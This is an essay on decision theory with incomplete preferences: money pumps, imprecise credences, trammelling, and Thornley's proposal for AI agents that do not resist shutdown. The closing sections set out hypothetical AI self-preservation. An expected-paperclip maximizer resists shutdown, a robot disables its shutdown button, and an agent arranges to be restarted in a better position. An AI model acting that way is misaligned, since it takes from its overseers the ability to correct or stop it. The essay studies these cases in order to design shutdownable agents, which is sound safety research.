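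The same is true of uprooting the cactus by hand, if we again allow mixtures of the two valuations. A lottery with a 70% chance of free moths and a 30% chance of beetles is worth 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 6 = 1.1 on the pessimistic valuation and 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.9 on the optimistic one. Uprooting is worth less on both, at 0 and 3, so maximality no longer permits it once the conservationist counts the lottery as an option.

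Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best on some acceptable probability function, and concludes that this is nearly the same as maximizing expected utility. That is true of a single decision, but as a commenter noted, the agent may use one probability function today and another tomorrow, so there may be no single function that fits all its choices.

Such options may also be hard to identify. Thornley argued that donating exactly $5 to a charity can't be best, because no amount of reflection would show it to be better than both a $4.99 donation and a $5.01 donation. Another commenter objected that the three donations might be equally good, and Thornley conceded that the test fails. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that being best on one probability function is weak support for an option that may be terrible on another.

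Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that maximality gives a single outlier too much weight. If A is better than B on every acceptable probability function except one, the agent has no preference, just as if the functions were evenly divided. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) proposes that preferences should come in degrees. One suggested measure is the difference between the midpoints of two intervals divided by the sum of their half-widths. The free moths have a midpoint of 2.5 and uprooting has a midpoint of 1.5, so the free moths are better to degree 1 / (3.5 + 1.5) = 0.2. Bought moths and uprooting both have a midpoint of 1.5, so neither is better to any degree.

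Clifton's objection is that comparing midpoints violates independence. Vinding gives an example in which a background prospect Z is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on four valuations:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A and Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B and Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Without Z, A has the higher midpoint, but when Z is added to both, B does. Vinding replies that this reversal may be acceptable, since Z changes which valuations are the extreme ones, and that maximality has worse implications. But an agent that fills the gaps in its preferences by comparing midpoints is no closer to maximizing expected utility than the policy-maker who looks at the worst case, because both gain completeness by giving up independence.

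### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that a perfectly rational agent must have precise credences. Suppose an agent's credence in rain is imprecise, ranging from 10% to 80%. It knows in advance that someone will offer it two bets, one straight after the other:

| | Rain | No rain | Expected value if rain is 10% likely | Expected value if rain is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
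| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Maximality permits the agent to refuse each bet when it is offered. Refusing both is a dominated strategy, because accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. An agent with a precise credence would not refuse both, because A is unattractive only if its credence in rain is above 60%, and B only if it is below 40%.

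The agent could instead apply maximality to whole plans, which would rule out refusing both. Elga objects that if the agent cares only about money, refusing A gives it no reason to accept B, since B pays the same whether or not anyone offered A. But an agent that foresees this could accept A, and so avoid refusing both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, contends that Elga's argument falls short, and *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* proposes a decision theory to answer it.

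Elga also considers using the midpoint of the range, which is 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga argues that if the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to justify that price. This objection applies to Vinding's midpoints too.

The two bets form a small world because the agent knows every offer and every payoff, and only lacks much evidence about rain. If it refused A without knowing that B was coming, missing the $5 would not show that it was irrational by Gustafsson's standard. Elga's case is therefore a stronger argument against an agent that has gaps in a small world than against one whose gaps come from unawareness. The money pump for completeness raises a similar difficulty for agents with gaps in general.

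### Ignoring unawareness on practical grounds

One might accept the argument and still ignore it, since if no action is better than any other, nothing is lost by acting as though some are. DiGiovanni replies that honesty and compassion can still guide someone who has no idea about the total consequences of their actions. It also matters which premise is wrong. Someone who thinks we may set aside the consequences we are clueless about should probably work on near-term problems, while someone who trusts best guesses about everything should take even very speculative considerations into account.

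Another practical defence of precise numbers is that people who use them make better decisions. This is a reasonable argument for forecasts that someone can check. DiGiovanni objects that it is circular when applied to total consequences, because judging which decisions were better requires precise expected values. Developers who care only about how an AI performs on tasks they can score may avoid this problem. They could prefer an AI that always reaches a verdict, even if its verdicts about the distant future are arbitrary.

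### Gaps in values

Preferences can also be incomplete when the agent knows exactly what each option would lead to. Someone who knows that one charity would teach two more people to read and another would help two more people live to sixty may still be unable to rank the charities. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe that people who regard two goods as incommensurate are irrational under orthodox decision theory, which offers them no advice. They argue for revising the theory, since such preferences are common in ordinary life.

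Bradley's representation gives the donor pairs of probability and utility functions in which the utilities disagree about fully described outcomes. The policy-maker's pairs share the same utilities and differ only in their probabilities. Thinking of household size closed the policy-maker's gap, but only because they could say how likely small households were. More facts about reading and longevity might help the donor, but they aren't guaranteed to.

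An observer can't tell the two kinds of gap apart just by improving one option slightly, because both can remain afterward. If the conservationist still has no preference when the moths are free, they may not know what will happen to the cleared land. Or they may know that the moths would help farms and uprooting would help native plants, but be unable to say which matters more. Describing the results in full would remove the gap only if not knowing them was its sole cause.

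## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

An agent with a preferential gap cannot be an expected utility maximizer, because assigning a single number to each option cannot represent its preferences. If such an agent can still avoid dominated strategies, premise 1 of the coherence argument is false. The main argument that it can't avoid them is a money pump for completeness.

### The small-improvement test

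Thornley argues that completeness is not trivially true, because an agent that has to choose between two things may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Someone offered either of two pots of ten dollars has no preference, but would prefer either pot if a dollar were added to it. Someone offered either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. The first person is indifferent, and the second has a preferential gap. Either might decide by tossing a coin, so an observer can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap by a single choice.

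Thornley models a gap as an imprecise exchange rate between two things the agent cares about. Suppose the egg scores 10 for money and 0 for sentiment, and the album scores 0 for money and 10 for sentiment. The owner gives money a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, gives sentiment the rest, and prefers one option to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range.

| | Score if money has a weight of 0.4 | Score if money has a weight of 0.6 |
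|---|---|---|
| Album | 6 | 4 |
| Egg | 4 | 6 |
| Egg with a small improvement (11 for money) | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Egg with a large improvement (16 for money) | 6.4 | 9.6 |

With the small improvement, the album is still ahead at a weight of 0.4, so the gap remains. The large improvement puts the egg ahead at both weights. An owner with a single weight of 0.5 would score the egg and the album at 5 each, so any improvement to either would decide the choice.

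The test works only if the agent's preferences are transitive. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If the drinker cares only about taste, they are indifferent between one lump and two, and still indifferent when the one lump is improved to three. They have no preferential gap, but their preferences violate transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the preferences are complete.

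### From the egg to the album and back

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the standard money pump for completeness in 1997. Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, and the album B. The owner prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. They start with the egg and know that a dealer will offer to swap it for the album and, if they accept, will then offer the egg back in exchange for the album and one dollar.

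The owner doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so they may accept the first offer. They don't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so they may accept the second. If they accept both, they have the egg again but one dollar less, although they could have kept the egg for free. If they decide on each offer by tossing a fair coin, they keep the egg half the time, end up with the album a quarter of the time, and lose the dollar a quarter of the time.

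This money pump is non-forcing: the owner's preferences permit each step towards the loss but don't require all of them. The academic's cyclic preferences, by contrast, required paying the dean. Gustafsson considers non-forcing pumps implausible as schemes for making money, since the dealer may end up with an egg in place of an album. But premise 1 is only the claim that the agent is open to a dominated strategy. An owner who settles every gap by tossing a coin is open to one, so an agent with gaps needs a better way of choosing.

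### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. An owner who has given up the egg may keep the album but may not take the egg minus a dollar. If they decide on the first offer by tossing a coin, they now end up with the egg half the time and the album the other half.

The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes required the agent to act against its preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can reason backward from its later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between two other options, X and Y. The policy conflicts with its preferences only if it prefers X to Y and the policy forbids X. The policy forbids X only if the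 agent prefers A to X. By transitivity, it then prefers A to Y as well, so both remaining options are worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

To keep the professorship without paying the dean, the academic with cyclic preferences would have to refuse to swap A for C at the last step, despite preferring C to A. The egg's owner only has to break a tie in a particular way.

If the owner doesn't know the trades in advance, the policy may leave them with nothing they are allowed to choose. For example, they might give up the egg expecting the album, then find that the dealer has lost the album and will return the egg only for one dollar or two. Thornley would blame this loss on the owner's ignorance, as Gustafsson does when an agent loses to someone who knows more.

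### Whether past options should matter

Gustafsson objects to letting past options affect present choices. His money pumps rely on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. On this principle, once the owner has the album, the earlier chance to keep the egg is irrelevant, so taking the egg minus a dollar is no more irrational than it would be for someone who had never owned the egg.

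He therefore concludes that the first trade is the mistake. An owner who ends up a dollar poorer has no reason to regret the second trade, in which they gave up the album for something they liked no less, whereas in the first they gave up something better than what they ended up with. Gustafsson adds that what an agent will do later can't affect whether its present choice is rational. The first trade is therefore irrational even if the owner would have kept the album, and the owner should keep the egg as a precaution.

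This precaution defeats Chang's money pump, but Gustafsson uses it to build one that is forcing. The owner again starts with the egg and knows that the dealer will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as the owner accepts one:

| Offer | Result of accepting |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to end the matter | Egg minus $1 |
| 2. Pay $2 to end the matter | Egg minus $2 |
| 3. Swap the egg for the album | Album |
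| 4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | Album minus $1 |

The owner can keep the egg for free by refusing all four offers. But at the last offer, the owner has a gap between the egg and the album minus $1, and might choose either. Accepting the third offer gives the album, while refusing it could lead to the album minus $1 and couldn't lead to anything the owner prefers to the album. The owner would therefore accept the third offer as a precaution. This means that accepting the second offer gives the egg minus $2 and refusing it leads to the album, and again the owner might choose either. So refusing the first offer could lead to the egg minus $2, and couldn't lead to anything the owner prefers to the egg minus $1, which they get by accepting. The owner accepts the first offer as a precaution too, and pays $1 for an egg they already had.

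Thornley's policy blocks this scheme. An owner who has refused the album won't take the album minus a dollar, and one who has refused to pay $1 won't pay $2. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the egg or the album, so the owner has nothing to guard against. Gustafsson grants that such a rule would defeat his argument if rationality required it. He denies that it does, because the owner's only reason to avoid the album minus a dollar was that they could have had the album itself, and by the last offer they no longer can.

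To predict what an AI will do, however, we only need to know whether it would follow the policy, not whether rationality requires it to. An AI that reliably follows the policy can foresee how it will break its own ties. Gustafsson considers an agent who is certain of this, and replies that certainty should make no difference because his argument makes no assumptions about the agent's beliefs. This seems to be the weakest step, because an owner who is sure they will never take the egg minus $2 has no reason to pay a dollar to avoid taking it.

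A theorem by the economist Peter Hammond also supports completeness. According to the theorem, an agent can avoid regrettable consequences in all predictable circumstances only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. But Hammond's framework treats what remains of a decision as a new decision, so an option the agent has already turned down can't count against a later one. Anyone who accepts Thornley's policy also rejects this assumption.

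### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Thornley's policy deals with options that an agent has turned down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which Petersen wrote partly to defend Thornley's proposal for AI that doesn't resist shutdown, gives a more general rule and proves results about it. The rule extends one called strong maximality, which Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposed for agents with incomplete preferences. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans, which specify what to choose in every situation the agent might reach. At each choice, the agent does the following:

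1. It lists the plans that are still available.
2. It removes every plan that is worse than another on the list.
3. It removes any remaining plan that it considers exactly as good as a removed one, and repeats this until no more plans drop out.
4. It chooses any plan that is left, except one that was worse at an earlier point than another plan acceptable at that time.

In Chang's money pump, the owner can keep the egg, swap it for the album and stop, or make both swaps and end with the egg minus a dollar. The third plan is worse than the first, so step 2 removes it. Suppose the owner chooses the second plan and swaps the egg for the album. The owner can now keep the album or take the egg minus a dollar, and neither is worse than the other. Under step 4, the owner keeps the album, because ending with the egg minus a dollar was worse than keeping the egg when both were available.

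Step 3 matters only if preferences aren't fully transitive. For example, an agent might prefer A+ to A, be indifferent between A and B, and have a preferential gap between A+ and B. Step 2 removes A, and step 3 removes B because B is exactly as good as A.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if they never even permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The owner who tosses coins is unexploitable but not opportunistic. How an agent fares may also depend on how it plans, so Petersen considers several kinds:

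| Kind of agent | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Considers only the current offer | With Bradley's rule, it is unexploitable if there is no uncertainty. |
| Naive | Picks an acceptable plan without asking whether it will later stick to it | With Petersen's rule, it is opportunistic under certainty, and under uncertainty if the probabilities don't depend on its later plans. |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and reasons backward | With Petersen's rule, it is opportunistic under certainty and uncertainty, even if the probabilities depend on its later plans. |
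| Resolute | Adopts a plan and keeps to it, even against its later preferences | It never carries out a plan that was worse at the start, so no separate proof is needed. |

The condition on probabilities for naive agents excludes unusual cases, such as a prize whose size depends on someone's prediction of what the agent will do after seeing it. In ordinary cases, a plan that a naive agent finds acceptable now will remain acceptable later, and any plan it finds acceptable later would have been acceptable earlier.

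Sophisticated agents have a different difficulty, because they reason backward from a prediction of each later choice, and a gap leaves that choice open. Petersen borrows a method from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent solves a separate version of the problem for each way it might break a later tie, then compares the solutions. If the owner would keep the album at the second offer, the first offer is a choice between the egg and the album, and either is acceptable. If the owner would instead take the egg minus a dollar, they should keep the egg at the first offer.

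This method isn't always enough with Bradley's original rule, because backward reasoning compares only a few options at a time. The album and the egg minus a dollar are both acceptable when they are the only options, but the egg minus a dollar is unacceptable when the egg is also available. Petersen's fourth step retains the earlier comparison.

These results undermine premise 1, since they describe agents that avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility. However, Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same and that its credences are precise. The proofs therefore apply better to someone who can't compare an egg with an album than to the policy-maker whose gap came from a range of probabilities.

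Others have also argued that incomplete preferences can be rational over time. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley considers someone who cannot compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari and must make a sequence of choices between them. He concludes that this person can be rational throughout, but that the link between preferring something and being permitted to choose it is subtler than theorists usually assume. Petersen's journal article, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, starts from the economist Robert Aumann's claim that completeness neither describes people accurately nor is compelling as a norm. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the article characterizes the most permissive choice rule of its kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

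### What the other axioms owe to completeness

If the money pump for completeness fails, parts of the case for the other axioms fail too. Gustafsson assumes completeness when he defends transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that expected utility requires. His pump against cycles of strict preference, like the academic's, works without completeness, as does one other. But an agent can violate transitivity without a cycle, by preferring A to B and B to C while having a preferential gap between A and C. The dean's schemes fail against this agent because it doesn't prefer C to A. Gustafsson uses completeness to rule out such preferences.

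The other pump exploits one way of violating independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. It holds the lottery between B and C, and a dealer asks for a dollar to leave the agent alone. If the agent refuses and the coin selects B, the dealer will offer A in exchange for B. The agent foresees that it would accept, so refusing to pay effectively gives it the lottery between A and C. If having the lottery between B and C instead is worth more than a dollar to the agent, it pays, although it could have kept that lottery for free by refusing both the payment and the trade.

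This scheme works only if the agent's preference reverses when A and B become parts of lotteries. If the agent instead prefers A to B but has a preferential gap between the two lotteries, no preference forces it to pay, and the pump fails. This pattern also violates expected utility theory, but Gustafsson again relies on completeness to exclude it. His argument for continuity needs completeness, transitivity and the stronger version of independence, so it loses support too.

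Bradley argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. He instead proposes Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. An agent satisfies this condition exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all the agent's preferences. Petersen's main results require nothing stronger. So without completeness, money pumps support a much weaker kind of consistency than expected utility maximization.

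### Whether an agent gains by filling its gaps

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have a different argument against incomplete preferences. They consider agents that keep what they have unless someone offers them something they prefer, and argue that such agents would do better if they committed in advance to certain trades. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two situations. In one, it has the egg and can swap it for the album. In the other, it has the album and can swap it for the egg plus a dollar.

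| | Has the egg, can get the album | Has the album, can get the egg plus $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Egg | Album |
| Accept both swaps | Album | Egg plus $1 |

If the agent refuses both swaps, it is equally likely to end up with the egg or the album. If it accepts both, those chances stay the same, but it gets an extra dollar whenever it gets the egg. When the two situations aren't equally likely, it can get a similar improvement by accepting one of the swaps only some of the time. An agent that commits to both swaps acts as if it ranked the egg plus a dollar above the album and the album above the egg. This in effect fills the gap in its preferences and leaves it better off.

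The improvement appears only when the agent compares the overall chances. Within each column of the table, the agent has no preference between the two results, so one could argue that it may refuse both swaps. Philosophers call such cases opaque sweetening. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent should compare the overall chances. If so, Wentworth and Lorell are right that refusing both swaps is a mistake.

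Petersen replies that the mistake comes from the habit of keeping what one has. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality compares whole plans, so it rules out refusing both swaps. It may still choose any of the other three plans: accept both swaps, make sure it ends up with the album, or keep the egg when it has it and take the egg plus a dollar when it doesn't. It has no preference among these, so it avoids the loss without completing its preferences.

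Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because once the agent has chosen a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen's article had already addressed this with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but this doesn't mean it preferred that one. It could equally well have set off toward the other.

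A similar dispute arose over Thornley's policy. Thornley pointed out that an agent following it might swap A for B, swap B back for A, and then refuse to swap A for B+, an improved version of B. If the first two swaps show indifference, an agent with complete preferences should accept the third. A commenter replied that an expected utility maximizer who liked A best could do the same, since it need not take the shortest route to A. That is right about a single sequence of choices, and it resembles Shah's point that some utility function fits any behaviour. But if the agent faced the same choices many times, starting afresh each time, an observer could see it sometimes choose the egg and sometimes the album, even after someone added a dollar to the egg. No fixed ranking of the egg and the album explains this pattern. Wentworth's objection therefore matters more for predicting what an agent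 will do in the middle of a plan than for predicting which plan it will choose.

### Marbles and matchsticks

Incomplete preferences also cause difficulties under uncertainty, even without a money pump. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks but often can't weigh one against the other. She has a gap between keeping what she has and swapping two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and swapping two matchsticks for four marbles. Someone then offers her the Hard Game, in which a coin toss decides which of the two swaps she makes.

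On average, the Hard Game brings Mira one extra matchstick and one extra marble. She would happily accept that as a gift, which suggests she should want to play. But she doesn't prefer either of the game's results to what she has, and she doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake. Under a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. This seems to forbid Mira from preferring the game.

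Mira can't obey this principle if she also satisfies independence. Lederman assumes that she values each extra matchstick equally and each extra marble equally, and that she doesn't mind risk. The proof uses three games, in which every result is equally likely:

| Game | Possible changes in (matchsticks, marbles) |
|---|---|
| Die roll | (+4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, +4), (0, −4) |
| Improved die roll | (+4, 0), (−4, +4), (0, +4), (+4, −4) |
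| Hard Game | (+4, −2), (−2, +4) |

An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is worth nothing to Mira, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles. By independence, the die roll, which combines these two gambles, is also worth nothing to her. The improved die roll adds four marbles to one of its losses and four matchsticks to the other, so she prefers it to what she has. Two of its results, (−4, +4) and (0, +4), differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of either is as good to her as their average, (−2, +4). Likewise, an even chance of the other two is as good to her as their average, (+4, −2). By independence again, the improved die roll is as good to her as the Hard Game. Mira must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has, even though she prefers neither of its prizes to what she has.

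This can happen with weights like those for the egg and the album. Suppose Mira gives matchsticks a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 and gives marbles the rest. Gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles is then worth between −0.2 and 2.2. Gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks has the same range, but it is worth most when the first exchange is worth least. The two exchanges average 1 at every weight, so an agent that compares gambles by expected value at every weight prefers to play.

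Lederman also considers giving up independence. He shows that Mira can obey Negative Dominance and still value a game at its average result whenever she can rank all its prizes against one another. She would then accept a game that gave her four matchsticks and four marbles on heads and took two of each on tails, but she wouldn't have to accept the Hard Game. However, suppose someone offers her two Hard Games on the same coin toss, with heads and tails reversed in the second. Playing both guarantees her two of each, but she may refuse both if she considers each game separately. Like the agent who refused Elga's two bets, she would have to compare whole plans to avoid this.

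Complete preferences would avoid the puzzle, since Mira would then prefer at least one of the prizes. Lederman takes this as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that rationality requires completeness. If four matchsticks are neither better nor worse for Mira than two marbles, nor exactly as good, and she knows this, it is hard to see what reason anyone could give her to form a preference. An AI trained on its average results over many Hard Games would probably learn to play, since playing a hundred of them yields roughly a hundred extra matchsticks and a hundred extra marbles. But that training would push it towards independence, and it could still have a gap between four matchsticks and two marbles.

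## Whether growing awareness completes an agent's preferences

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps by remembering what it has turned down, but its past choices may then restrict its later ones. Trammelling happens when repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent may choose, so that it acts as if its preferences were more complete. If trammelling went far enough, the agent would behave like an expected utility maximizer, and the coherence argument would predict its behaviour fairly well even if premise 1 is false. Trammelling could also defeat a proposal for AI that does not resist shutdown, because the proposal needs certain gaps to last.

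### A proposal that needs lasting gaps

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley considers how to design a useful agent that leaves its shutdown button working and under human control. Theorems by Thornley and by Nate Soares and colleagues suggest that this is hard if the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose such an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one. If the long life becomes slightly better, the agent prefers it and has a reason to resist shutdown. If the short life becomes slightly better, the agent has a reason to seek shutdown. The agent has neither reason only when it is exactly indifferent, which is rare.

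In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferential gaps instead. Such an agent would have preferences between possible lives of the same length, but a gap between any two lives of different lengths. For example, an agent that wants paperclips would rather make five than four in a two-day life, but it has no preference between making one in a one-day life and making any number in a two-day life. Ordinary gaps are narrower. Someone who can't decide between pistachio and mint ice cream would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it.

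One might expect this agent to toss a coin between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley replies that neither action settles how long the agent will live. Each only changes the probabilities, and the agent has no reason to pay for such a change. Similarly, someone who is about to get a free ice cream, with the flavour picked by a spinning wheel, won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel if they have no preference among the flavours. In Thornley's main example, resisting costs the agent one paperclip on the first day:

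| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a one-day life | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in a one-day life | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of a two-day life | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips in a two-day life | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting shutdown with allowing it separately for each length of life, finds that allowing it is better for both lengths, and allows it. Thornley calls this neutrality. If trammelling made the agent act as though it preferred two paperclips in a two-day life to one in a one-day life, it could have a reason to give something up for the longer life.

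### How a new option can settle an old gap

Petersen shows in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* how trammelling can occur when an agent discovers a new option. Suppose the owner has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, and a dealer offers them either the album or the egg plus a dollar. They have a gap between these options too, and they choose the album. They discover only afterwards that the dealer would give them the egg alone in exchange for the album.

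If the owner never chooses anything worse than an option they have turned down, they can't take the egg, because they refused the egg plus a dollar, so they have to keep the album. They still don't prefer the album to the egg, but an observer will see them keep the album every time this situation arises.

An owner who dropped the rule could choose either, but might end up with the egg after refusing the egg plus a dollar. They couldn't blame this on unawareness, because by the second choice they would know what they had refused and could still avoid the loss by keeping the album. So the owner must give up either some freedom of choice or some protection against dominated strategies.

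The situation is different if the owner knows about the possible swap from the start. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the dealer will offer it. They have three plans, which we can score with the same weights for money as before:

| | Score if money has a weight of 0.4 | Score if money has a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the egg plus a dollar | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Take the album and keep it | 6 | 4 |
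| Take the album and swap it for the egg if possible | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The third plan is worse than the first at both weights, so the owner rules it out immediately and chooses freely between the other two. If they take the album and the dealer then offers the swap, they refuse, but only because they are carrying out a plan they were free not to choose. Petersen doesn't count this as trammelling. If the chance of the offer were below 80%, the third plan would beat the first at the lower weight, and the owner could make the swap too.

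The unaware owner never compares all three plans. They choose between the album and the egg plus a dollar, and later between the album and the egg. They could pick either option if they faced only one of these choices, but the first choice restricts the second.

### How far trammelling can go

Petersen proves two results about trammelling under awareness growth. Both concern agents that follow a version of Dynamic Strong Maximality extended to take newly discovered choices into account.

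If an agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs. Suppose the dealer had first offered only the egg or the album, and the owner took the album before discovering they could swap it for the egg. The owner could still choose either, because both were acceptable when first compared, and an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options disappear.

If new outcomes appear, trammelling can occur, but only up to a limit. Suppose we can sort all outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. Under Thornley's proposal, one-day lives would form one class, two-day lives another, and so on. The best outcome in a class isn't worse than any other outcome, so no earlier refusal can rule it out. The agent can therefore always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

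This guarantee is limited because the best outcomes may not be available. If the only outcomes are the album, the egg and the egg plus a dollar, there are two classes, and the guarantee covers the album and the egg plus a dollar. But an owner who has taken the album can then get only the egg without the dollar, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The agent is sure to have a free choice only when the best outcomes from at least two classes are available at the same time.

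The limit also requires comparability to be transitive, so if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The owner's preferences fail this requirement once we include a greatly improved egg. The owner can compare the improved egg with both the ordinary egg and the album, but can't compare the ordinary egg with the album. Thornley's agents meet the requirement if they can compare all lives of the same length, because no improvement is large enough to make lives of different lengths comparable. The result therefore fits the shutdown proposal better than it fits the ordinary gaps in people's values.

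Preferences must be transitive as well. Suppose an agent prefers A to C and C to B, but has a gap between A and B. It may choose B over A and then discover that it could swap B for C. If it keeps B, it passes up something better, but if it takes C, it gets something worse than the A it refused. An agent with transitive preferences would have preferred A to B and avoided this problem.

The results under awareness growth exclude chance events, which matter here because Thornley's proposal is about actions that make shutdown more or less probable. Petersen suspects that including them would not change the main conclusions, but leaves this for later work. For agents that know all their future choices, Petersen's case against trammelling is an informal argument, not a proof.

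### When the agent is certain how long it will live

Thornley has a separate reason to doubt that trammelling would lead to resistance. To start acting as though it preferred a two-day life to a one-day life, an agent would have to choose between options when it was certain how long it would live under each. Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces such a choice, because it gives every length of life some probability whichever option it chooses. If it ruled out a length, it could never change its mind by conditionalization, just as the agent that ruled out hail could not.

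But an agent that has never considered early shutdown hasn't ruled it out, and may think it highly probable as soon as the possibility occurs to it. Suppose a robot can take a one-day job making three paperclips or a two-day job making five. It assumes it will finish whichever job it starts, and takes the two-day job. It then discovers that its operators want to switch it off after one day, when it will have made two paperclips. If it is certain that complying means a one-day life and that disabling the button means finishing the job, it has to disable the button, because it has already refused three paperclips in a one-day life and complying would give it only two.

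Thornley's argument can survive this example if the robot treats shutdown as possible at any time. It can do this without knowing what might cause a shutdown, because it only has to list the days on which one could happen. If both lengths of time before shutdown are possible whatever the robot does, neither of its options is worse than the job it refused, because Thornley's agents have no preference between a certain length and a mixture of lengths. The earlier refusal then has no effect. If disabling the button would also leave the robot with fewer paperclips at each length, neutrality requires it to leave the button alone. Designers could therefore reduce the danger by training agents to expect that they might be shut down on any day for reasons they haven't thought of.

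Neutrality has exceptions even when an agent's awareness does not grow. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley would deal with such accidents by providing several ways to shut the agent down.

A harder case is an agent that would take its survival as evidence that it is powerful. If it resisted and survived, it might expect to make ten paperclips in a two-day life, compared with three if it had allowed shutdown. Allowing shutdown is still better in a one-day life, so neutrality doesn't determine which option it chooses. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, such weak resistance raises its chance of a two-day life only from 10% to 10.01%. The reply depends on the agent drawing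 exactly this conclusion from its survival, which designers would need to test.

### Wentworth's objection and Petersen's reply

Wentworth objects that once an agent has chosen a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. This is more worrying when the choice is about shutdown. Wentworth imagines an agent with a preferential gap between having its shutdown button pressed and not having it pressed. When its operators turn it on, it happens to pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and it then stops anyone who tries. Wentworth argues that for safety, we should care about what the agent does, not which plans were acceptable to it at the start.

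Petersen agreed that a gap alone would not make an agent safe. An agent that was certain of the results might choose arbitrarily between the two plans. But the gap removes the agent's reason to accept a loss to make one result more likely than the other, and Thornley's other conditions are meant to ensure that it then leaves the button alone. An agent with complete preferences would strictly prefer at least some lives to others of a different length, and so have a reason to interfere.

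Wentworth came to see the desired behaviour as evidence of a gap in the agent's preferences. The agent should refuse to spend resources on either getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed, but should still work towards better results in both cases. A standard expected utility maximizer can't do all this across a wide enough range of cases. The remaining question for Wentworth was whether capable agents that follow Petersen's rule would keep behaving this way in a rich environment. Petersen was optimistic because of the limits on trammelling, but had not yet formally combined the rule with Thornley's conditions.

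Another participant described an agent that has A and can trade it for B, and then trade B for A+. If the agent foresees both trades but keeps A, it misses a sure gain. An AI might similarly let its operators switch it off after arranging to be restarted later in a better position. Petersen's rule allows the agent to end up with either A+ or B, so a gap in its preferences doesn't prevent it from passing through B on the way to A+. How far this threatens Thornley's proposal depends on what counts as the end of a life. If a temporary pause doesn't count, the AI could prefer one way of being paused and restarted to another.

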